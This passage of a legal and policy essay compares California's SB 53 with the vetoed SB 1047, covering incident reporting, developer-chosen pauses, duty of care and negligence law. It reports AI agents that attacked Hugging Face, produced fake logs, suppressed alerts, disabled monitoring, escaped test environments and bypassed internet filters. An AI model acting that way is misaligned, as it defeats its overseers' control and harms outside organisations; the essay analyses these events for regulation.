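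The state took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow may not have known about the fake logs, because METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did not publish their analysis until 26 August. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident met the fourth part, and the office's opinion does not bind a court.

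If the attack was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to notify the office, and its public announcement would not have counted as a report. Reporting on time would not have required OpenAI to stop testing. *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi and others, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the proposed federal FRONTIER bill would define the same term with four triggers, three of which require no harm.

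The public knows more about the attack than the Act required OpenAI to disclose, but only because OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate. OpenAI limited what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period they reviewed as 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI first detected irregular activity. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

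### Use inside the company

The models that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, and SB 53 requires the least of developers when they use models internally. The Act requires periodic summaries of a company's risk assessments but sets no limit on internal use, whatever the results. A company could report that an internal model poses a serious risk of escaping its control and still let engineers use it.

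The Act does not expressly require the Office of Emergency Services to read the summaries. The Office must review developers' incident reports, but for the summaries the Act requires only a confidential way to submit them and strict limits on which staff can see them. The provision that allows reports to be forwarded to the governor or other agencies covers incident and whistleblower reports but does not mention the summaries. The annual public report also leaves them out.

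It is unclear whether testing a model counts as using it. The definition of catastrophic risk lists a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model separately, so a company could argue that an evaluation is part of development and that its summaries need not cover it. One could argue the opposite because the framework must address the risk that a model will circumvent oversight during internal use, which is close to what happened in July. In August, OpenAI called on lawmakers to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Act does not currently require this.

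OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint that the California Attorney General filed in November. In October, the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*. Because those agents were at work and not in a test, their behavior could fit the fourth part of the incident definition better than the Hugging Face attack does. That would still depend on whether they used deception and whether the risk had materially increased. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the behavior, because incident reports are confidential.

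### The halts that developers chose

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026 without a state order. In July, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED.

More pauses followed in August. On 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened security controls. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause would last until those controls were in place. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six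 days after that run began, OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause came in late September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter restricting its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models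 After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

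These decisions are evidence that a developer with discretion will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public. In most of the other cases, the developer stopped only after its models had escaped or attacked someone. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It did not stop when those signs appeared, and SB 53 did not require it to.

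The developers also decided when most of these halts would end. OpenAI did not need any outsider to agree that its controls were good enough before it resumed its largest run on 28 August. The Act puts one limit on an announced pause. A company that claimed to have stopped training for safety reasons but secretly continued would probably be making a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The company could still lawfully end the pause a day after announcing it.

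The companies were also under pressure when they made these choices. By September, the Attorney General had served OpenAI with a subpoena, members of Congress were demanding its records, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development. The events of 2026 cannot show whether OpenAI would have paused without this pressure. They also provide little evidence about companies that detected similar problems and carried on, since those companies have no reason to announce it.

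A firm under stronger competitive pressure might well decide not to pause. OpenAI paused while it had a leading model on sale or about to be, and Anthropic was pausing some of its own work at about the same time. A developer running out of money or about to be overtaken by rivals would lose much more by stopping for a month. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause supports this concern.

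In early September, Senator Wiener and two lawmakers from New York and Illinois urged the leading companies to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such an agreement could make a company less likely to lose ground by stopping, because its competitors would slow down too. The lawmakers presented it as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Wiener wrote SB 53, but the Act gives him no way to make the companies agree.

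## How would the vetoed SB 1047 have limited the same decisions?

SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier bill, would have made it unlawful to release a model that posed too great a risk of disaster. Developers would still have written their own safety rules and chosen their own tests, but the Attorney General could have challenged both in court as inadequate. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

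### Covered models and critical harm

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, defines a *covered model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. SB 53 uses the same number of operations but has no cost condition. SB 1047 had no revenue condition, so a start-up with no sales would have owed the same duties as Google if investors had paid for a large enough training run. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of the new version if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

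The bill aimed to prevent *critical harm*, which could take four forms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries them out or gives precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight;
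- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

This definition is broader than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a hacker blacked out a city by following a model's precise instructions, the attack could count under SB 1047, but it would not fit SB 53's category of attacks without meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 also covered a series of cyberattacks, while SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. However, SB 1047 never defined "mass casualties", while SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

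### Reasonable care and the ban on release

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a *safety and security protocol*, the counterpart of SB 53's framework, before starting to train a covered model. The protocol had to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's "duty to take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The invented one-page framework discussed earlier would have failed this last requirement, which SB 53 does not include.

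Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It would also have had to keep records of its tests detailed enough for third parties to repeat them.

The bill would have prohibited releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have prohibited using such a model inside the company, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A developer whose engineers used such a model to write code could therefore have broken the law even if it never released the model.

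SB 1047's ban would have covered only models that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could lawfully have released a model capable of helping with a weapon if its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later summarised the ban more broadly than the bill's text, as also prohibiting any model that "could enable critical harm".

The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

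- the quality of its protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer would not automatically have won a case by showing that its rivals were equally careless, or lost one because its precautions were weaker than theirs.

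### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Earlier drafts of SB 1047 would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024, lawmakers replaced that standard with a less demanding one, reasonable care.

The earlier standard, reasonable assurance, depended on what a developer could show about its model, while the later one, reasonable care, depended on how the developer behaved. Suppose a company runs every available test and still cannot tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. It would have failed the earlier standard because it could not give reasonable assurance that the model was safe. It might have met the later one, because a careful company could not have tested any further. But a careful company might also not release a model whose danger it could not measure, so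 good testing would not always have been enough.

The ban on release limited how much this change softened the bill, because the ban referred to the risk from the model and did not mention the developer's care. The Attorney General could have argued that a release was unlawful because the risk was unreasonable, even if the developer had worked diligently to reduce it. The developer would have replied that courts judge whether a risk is unreasonable partly by asking what a careful person would have done about it. The bill was vetoed, so no court decided between these readings.

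### The ability to shut a model down

SB 1047 would have required every developer, before it began training a model, to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*. This meant stopping the model's training and the operation of all copies and derivatives under the developer's control. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would also have needed to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run its models.

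SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not list the events that should trigger a shutdown. Developers would have had to describe those conditions in detail in their own protocols, taking into account the disruption a shutdown might cause to critical infrastructure such as hospitals or power grids. Developers would therefore normally have decided when to shut a model down.

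The definition did not cover copies of a model outside the developer's control, so a company that published its model weights would not have had to disable the copies other people downloaded.

### Audits, statements and incident reports

From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance with the whole section of the bill that contained its safety duties, including the duties of reasonable care. An auditor could therefore have reported that a developer's tests were too weak to count as reasonable care, even if the developer had followed its protocol exactly. The audit that lawmakers briefly added to SB 53 would not have covered that judgment.

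The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and let the Attorney General see the full version on request. Auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations or recklessly broke the audit rules would have faced penalties.

An executive at the level of chief technology officer or higher would also have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement would have had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the company's protocol would not be enough to prevent them, so the executive would have had to disclose any doubts about the safeguards.

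SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, even if no one was hurt. The incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, through events such as theft of the model's weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 involved both autonomous behaviour and failed controls. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but could not have relied on the absence of injuries to avoid reporting it.

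### What the Attorney General could have done

Under SB 1047, the largest penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

These penalties would have applied only if a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that merely left a required section out of its protocol would not have owed 10% of its training costs.

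The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, even if a violation had not yet caused harm. The court could have ordered a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, which SB 53 does not allow. The Attorney General could have sought damages too, including punitive damages. A company could not have used its terms of service to shift its liability under the bill to customers.

### What SB 1047 also left open

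SB 1047 set no capability thresholds, named no tests and prescribed no safeguards apart from a shutdown capability. The developer would have made these choices in its protocol, including how many questions a biology test should contain and how often a filter may fail, much as it does in an SB 53 framework.

SB 1047 would have let the state influence those choices without making them. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. From 2027, a state agency would have issued yearly guidance, approved by the board, on preventing unreasonable risks. Developers would have had to "consider" this guidance, along with industry best practices and federal guidance, but would not have had to follow it. If a company had ignored a recommended test and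 its model had later caused a disaster, the Attorney General would have had strong evidence of carelessness.

The main difference between the two laws is therefore who decides whether the developer's choices are good enough.

| Decision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Developer chooses; its protocol must aim at preventing unreasonable risk | Developer chooses and describes its approach |
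| Tests | Developer chooses with reasonable care, and keeps records that others could use to repeat them | Developer chooses and publishes summaries |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care, as judged by a court | Developer judges their adequacy |
| Security of model weights | Reasonable protections that suit the risk, including against sophisticated attackers | Developer describes its practices for unreleased weights |
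| Release | Unlawful if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Lawful once the report is out, unless the developer's framework forbids it |
| Internal use | Same ban, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance | No limit; the state receives summaries of risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must have the ability before training, and chooses when to use it | No duty |
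| Outside checks | Annual audit of compliance with the developer's safety duties | Developer discloses how far it used outsiders |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours; no harm needed | Report within 15 days; three of the four categories require harm |
| Remedies | Up to 10% or 30% of training cost for harmful or imminently dangerous violations; injunctions and damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

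SB 53 goes further than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 would have made developers publish their protocols and audit reports, but let them keep their test results in their own files and report their conclusions to the Attorney General. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and the results, whenever they release a new frontier model.

### One release under both laws

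Cedar, another invented developer, has annual revenue of $2 billion and spends $300 million on computing power to train a new model. Cedar finds in testing that the model can guide a person with basic biology training through most of the steps needed to make a known pathogen. It trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a program that blocks dangerous answers. Expert testers then make 400 attempts to get around these safeguards, and 20 succeed. Cedar then releases the model to everyone.

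Under SB 53, Cedar's compliance depends first on its own framework. Suppose the framework permits release if fewer than 1 in 10 attacks succeed, and Cedar follows it and publishes an accurate summary of the tests. Cedar has then complied with the Act, unless the Attorney General can persuade a court that a framework with such a loose limit is not a protocol to mitigate catastrophic risk. If the framework had set the limit at 1 in 50, Cedar would have broken its own rule and would face a penalty of up to $1 million. The model could stay on the market in either case.

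Before training began, SB 1047 would have required Cedar to have a protocol and a way to shut the model down. Cedar's own test results would have shown that the model could materially enable a critical harm. The case would then have depended on whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, which Cedar's limit of 1 in 10 would not have settled.

The Attorney General would probably start with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 50 times has a 92% chance. Cedar could reply that it suspends any account after three blocked requests, which limits the chance to about 14% per account. The Attorney General would then ask how easily an attacker could open another account.

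The court would also weigh the risk against the money and time needed to reduce it. Suppose a better filter would have cut the failure rate to 1 in 200, but would have cost $5 million and caused a six-week delay. An attacker making 50 attempts would have a 22% chance of success. Cedar would struggle to argue that a careful company would have skipped this filter when the danger was a deadly pathogen. Cedar would have a better defence if no stronger filter existed, if its competitors' filters failed 1 time in 5, or if experts testified that few people could use the instructions in a laboratory. Even then, the Attorney General could point out that Cedar might have offered the biology functions only to vetted laboratories.

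Cedar would probably lose on the first set of facts and could win or lose on the second. If Cedar lost, a judge could order it to withdraw the model before anyone was hurt. If the release also posed an imminent threat to public safety, Cedar could owe up to $30 million for a first violation.

SB 1047 also would not have given Cedar a number to aim for, so Cedar would have had to decide whether 1 in 20 was acceptable without knowing whether a court would later agree. Under SB 53, Cedar knows in advance whether 1 in 20 is acceptable because it wrote the number itself.

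### The arguments over the bill

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected mainly to SB 1047's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

This criticism of a computing threshold is reasonable, but it also applies to SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. One could argue in his defense that a badly chosen threshold matters less when it triggers only disclosure. But if small models are a serious danger, neither law does much about them.

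Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is only partly true of the enrolled text. The ban on release could have taken context into account, because a risk that is unreasonable in one setting may be reasonable in another. But the fixed duties, such as the annual audit and the shutdown capability, would have applied to every covered model, however harmless its uses.

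Finally, he argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and that the bill lacked an analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He did not specifically criticize the audits, the shutdown capability or the duty of care.

#### Vagueness

Opponents argued that developers could not know what the bill required. Terms such as "unreasonable risk", "materially enabling" and "other grave harms" left a great deal for judges to interpret. For ordinary products, courts can draw on many past accidents and established engineering practice. Nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted pandemics, and after a disaster almost any earlier decision might look careless.

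Supporters could reply that the law has long required people to take reasonable care without listing every precaution. The bill also listed four considerations for developers and provided for yearly guidance. A more precise statute would have had to set a number, such as the percentage of attacks that may succeed, and lawmakers were poorly placed to choose one. Cedar's uncertainty is real, but a company could have reduced it by making its safeguards stronger than seemed necessary, which was part of the bill's purpose.

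#### Open models

Critics also feared that the bill would discourage companies from publishing model weights. Researchers and small companies rely on open models because they can inspect, adapt and run them on their own computers. But anyone who downloads the weights can also train the refusals out of the model and run it without the developer's filter. Cedar's failure rate of 1 in 20 would mean little if it published its weights, because an attacker could remove the safeguards.

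SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to describe how the company tested for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A developer would have found it very hard to show that publishing the weights of a model as dangerous as Cedar's was reasonable.

Some of the bill's limits answered part of the criticism. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, and a company that spent heavily on modifying a model became responsible for its own version. Read literally, the definition of a *covered model derivative* included smaller fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which was oddly narrow because removing safeguards usually costs far less. The original developer's duty to consider later modifications would still have covered cheaper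 changes.

Critics were right that SB 1047 could have stopped some open-weight releases. Supporters would say it should have stopped them, because a company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. The disagreement is largely about how dangerous the most capable open models are likely to be.

#### Immature science

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53 that critics of AI safety measures consider the evidence too limited to justify regulation and fear that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. A developer cannot reliably measure whether its model would help someone build a weapon, so a law that depends on such measurements might punish companies for honest mistakes or force them to run tests of little value.

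Supporters of SB 1047 had evidence from people inside the industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an earlier draft, opens with a statement by current and former employees of frontier AI companies, who warned of risks that included losing control of autonomous systems. Their warnings did not prove the technology was dangerous, but they had reason to know things their employers did not publish.

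Weak science also supports a duty of care, because reasonable care depends on what was known and possible at the time. The duty would have become more demanding as tests improved, without a new statute. A company would have had to explain why it released a model that it could not properly test. Weak science is a stronger objection to a fixed threshold or a compulsory test, and SB 1047 contained neither.

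#### Incentives

SB 1047's duty of care would also have changed the legal effect of companies' own commitments. Under SB 53, a demanding framework creates legal risk because the developer can be penalised for breaking it. Under SB 1047, a weak protocol would have created legal risk because a court could have counted its poor quality against the company. Alder's strict framework would have been useful evidence in its defence, while Birch's lax one would have helped the Attorney General's case against it.

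SB 1047 might have discouraged companies from testing thoroughly, because a test that reveals a danger can become evidence in a lawsuit. To counter this, the bill would have made the rigour of a developer's investigation one of the four considerations, which would have counted against a company that avoided investigating. It is uncertain whether that would have been enough. The Attorney General would also have had to bring the case, and neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 gives much protection if that office lacks the staff or the will to sue.

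### How SB 53 became a disclosure law

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its final report came out in June 2025.

The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. It also compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking caused cancer. The comparison supports disclosure, since the developers of a dangerous product usually know the most about it. But the group did not treat companies' own accounts as enough, and it also highlighted independent evaluation.

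SB 53 was already in the legislature. In July 2025 its official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", referring to a planned public computing cluster and protection for employees, but by then the bill also required developers to publish safety protocols and transparency reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a "light-touch approach" that carried out the working group's recommendations.

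The committee's July amendments moved SB 53 slightly back towards SB 1047. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident, though the committee stressed that the bill would not require them to have that ability. The amendments also added annual audits, starting in 2030 to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. SB 1047 would have required its audits four years earlier.

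Lawmakers removed most of this in September, narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The enacted law also doesn't require developers to disclose whether they can shut down a model.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definitions. Under the July version, a catastrophic risk could arise from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident, and a model's ability to assist in a cyberattack counted as a dangerous capability. The enacted version dropped both provisions. But lawmakers broadened the law in one respect by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

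Under the July text, a developer would have had to report a loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was injured. It would also have had to report a model that deceived the developer to subvert monitoring, whether or not catastrophic risk had materially increased. The state would have found it much harder to conclude that the Hugging Face attack fell outside that version.

The reasons lawmakers removed each provision are uncertain. The committee had approved the July version by 10 votes to 0, so a lack of votes there does not explain the cuts. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations would support it only with changes. Anthropic backed it. Wiener also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. These pressures probably favoured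 disclosure rules, under which companies would publish policies that most of the largest developers already had.

SB 1047 would also have let a state agency change the computing thresholds by regulation, with the Board of Frontier Models' approval, whereas under SB 53 only the legislature can change them.

### Newsom's order of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom reopened several of these questions with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). He cited apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had defeated security controls and hacked other companies. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) noted that the order followed his veto of tougher rules.

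The order did not change the law or impose any duty on developers. It told the Government Operations Agency to recommend, by 16 November, whether amendments to state law would be feasible and effective. The agency had to consider at least four:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories to carry out periodic audits and evaluations;
- requiring independent verification of developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
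- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include more cases of lost control.

Each item has a counterpart in SB 1047, and some go further than the bill. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit, while the order contemplates on-site inspectors. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and the order adds a separate programme for testing that ability. Verification would follow standards that an independent organisation considers adequate, so developers would no longer be the only ones assessing their own documents.

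The order does not mention a duty of reasonable care or a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The agency was free to propose both, because the four listed amendments were a minimum. But under those four alone, an inspector could confirm that Cedar's kill switch worked and that its report was accurate, and Cedar could keep selling the model unless the verification standards limited how often its safeguards may fail.

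## Can general California law supply a duty of care?

General California law can supply the duty of care that SB 53 leaves out, but mainly for people who have already been hurt. Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care. Public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law let the state ask a court to stop dangerous or deceptive conduct. No frontier model has yet caused a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes, so courts have not had to decide how these laws would apply in such a case.

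### What the Act leaves in place

Under section 5(c) of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Act's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". They do not relieve anyone of those other duties or limit rights or remedies under existing law. But the clause creates no new duties, so if Birch, the invented firm with the 80% threshold, owed an injured person nothing under other law, it would still owe them nothing under section 5(c).

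The Act does displace one kind of law. Cities and counties may not enforce their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if they adopted them on or after 1 January 2025. Local prosecutors can still use general state law, including these three parts of it:

- **Negligence** makes a person or company pay for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care.
- **Public nuisance** covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Public officials can ask a court to order its removal, which lawyers call abatement.
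- **The Unfair Competition Law** prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts can issue injunctions and order a business to return money, and public prosecutors can seek civil penalties.

The word "unlawful" in California's Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT in effect practises psychotherapy without a licence, and calls the theories in that case and similar ones untested. SB 53 provides only for a penalty when a developer fails to follow its own framework, but the Attorney General could argue that the failure is also an unlawful business practice and seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. A developer would reply that the legislature chose the Act's remedy deliberately, but section 5(c) weakens that reply because it preserves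 existing remedies.

### Negligence, element by element

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a man with basic biology training uses Birch's model to make a pathogen and releases it, killing 60 people. Their families sue Birch.

California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so courts usually start by assuming a duty. Birch would object that a criminal did the killing. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant generally has no duty to protect people from a third party unless it has a special relationship with one of them or its own conduct added to the risk. The families would rely on the second exception and could cite *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), where the same court held a radio station liable after its contest led teenagers to race across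 Los Angeles and force another driver off the road.

Even then, a court may limit the duty on policy grounds, such as how foreseeable the harm was, how much a duty would burden the defendant, and whether insurance is available. SB 53 would help the families argue against such a limit. The legislature warned of biological attacks in its findings, and Birch's own framework would contain a threshold for them, so Birch could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. The finding on "due care" cannot create a duty by itself, but a court could cite it as evidence of public policy.

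A duty is easier to establish when the company knows that a particular user is dangerous. In *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), filed in San Francisco, the plaintiff pleads negligent entrustment, a claim also used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, which appears to describe the same suit, reports her allegation that OpenAI acknowledged her warning about a user as "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. A developer will often have no such warning about someone planning an attack in secret.

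To prove *breach*, the families must show that a reasonably careful developer would have done something that Birch did not. Judges and lawyers often compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent. For an AI-assisted pandemic, that probability is unknown. If Birch's experts put the yearly chance of an attack at 1 in a million and the families' experts put it at 1 in 1,000, the estimated value of a filter differs a thousandfold, and a jury has little basis for choosing between them.

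*Causation* would probably be the hardest element to prove in this case. Under California law, Birch's carelessness must have been a substantial factor in the deaths. The attacker may be dead, and he may have used textbooks, a friend's advice and three chatbots. Birch's logs could show what its model told him, but if Birch had published the model's weights and the attacker ran a copy at home, there might be no logs.

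In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs who could not identify which company had made the drug that injured them recover from several manufacturers according to market share. This exception would be hard to extend to chatbots, because the manufacturers had all used the same formula, while chatbots give different answers and have different safeguards. Birch could also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation, though courts often reject that argument if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

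Causation is simpler when a model acts on its own. If a developer's agents break into a hospital's network during a test, no human criminal stands between the company and the harm, and both organisations may have records of the intrusion. The developer could still argue that the hospital's weak security contributed, which would usually reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim.

The last element is *damage*. Negligence law does not compensate people for having been put at risk, so nobody could sue Birch in negligence merely because it released a dangerous model. Some actual losses are not recoverable either. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost trade after a leak from a gas storage site drove thousands of residents away, and the California Supreme Court held that they could not recover purely economic losses in negligence. If an AI agent shut down a payments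 network for two days, thousands of shops might together lose $2 billion in sales and have no negligence claim.

Courts are already handling suits over individual injuries. A 3 February 2026 order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists five suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco among those coordinated in one proceeding. In *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the plaintiff pleads wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. In other cases, survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that established law does not recognise their claims, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). Rulings in these cases will clarify whether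 chatbot makers owe a duty of care, but they will probably be less useful on causation in a pandemic, where the chain of events between the conversation and the victim is much longer.

### The published framework as evidence

SB 53 gives plaintiffs a developer's safety framework, which they might otherwise have had to obtain through litigation. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation's own safety rules can be evidence of what due care requires. The reasoning fits AI frameworks well, because a company that adopts a precaution has judged it practical and cannot easily claim later that it was impossible or far too expensive. If Alder promised in its framework to run a blocking program and switched it off before an attack, the framework would be strong evidence of breach.

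The families might also invoke a presumption in California's Evidence Code. A court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so breaking the framework breaks the statute. The developer would answer that lawmakers wrote SB 53 to inform the public, not to prevent pandemics. The Act's findings mention both transparency and catastrophic risk, so they support both sides. Even if it applied, the presumption would affect only breach, and the families would still have to prove the other elements of negligence.

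Following a framework is much weaker evidence of care, because the company wrote the standard it met. Birch would do better to show that its 80% threshold was normal in the industry. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, treats compliance with custom as evidence of care, but a court can still find negligence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

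Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) concluded in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a RAND primer, that developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability. On that view, plaintiffs could cite the more demanding frameworks described earlier against developers with less demanding ones. If two rivals screen conversations for help with pathogens and Birch does not, the families can point out that the precaution was available and affordable.

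Anthropic's distinction between its binding and voluntary documents also does not matter in negligence law. A jury could consider either one, whether or not the state can enforce it, because the question is what the company knew and could have done. A voluntary policy may even be better evidence, since it is usually more detailed.

This could make developers more reluctant to write down ambitious safeguards. But a vague framework creates a risk in negligence suits that it does not create under SB 53, because a developer that identified a danger and described no response to it would have to explain to a jury why it planned none.

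### The state's suit against OpenAI

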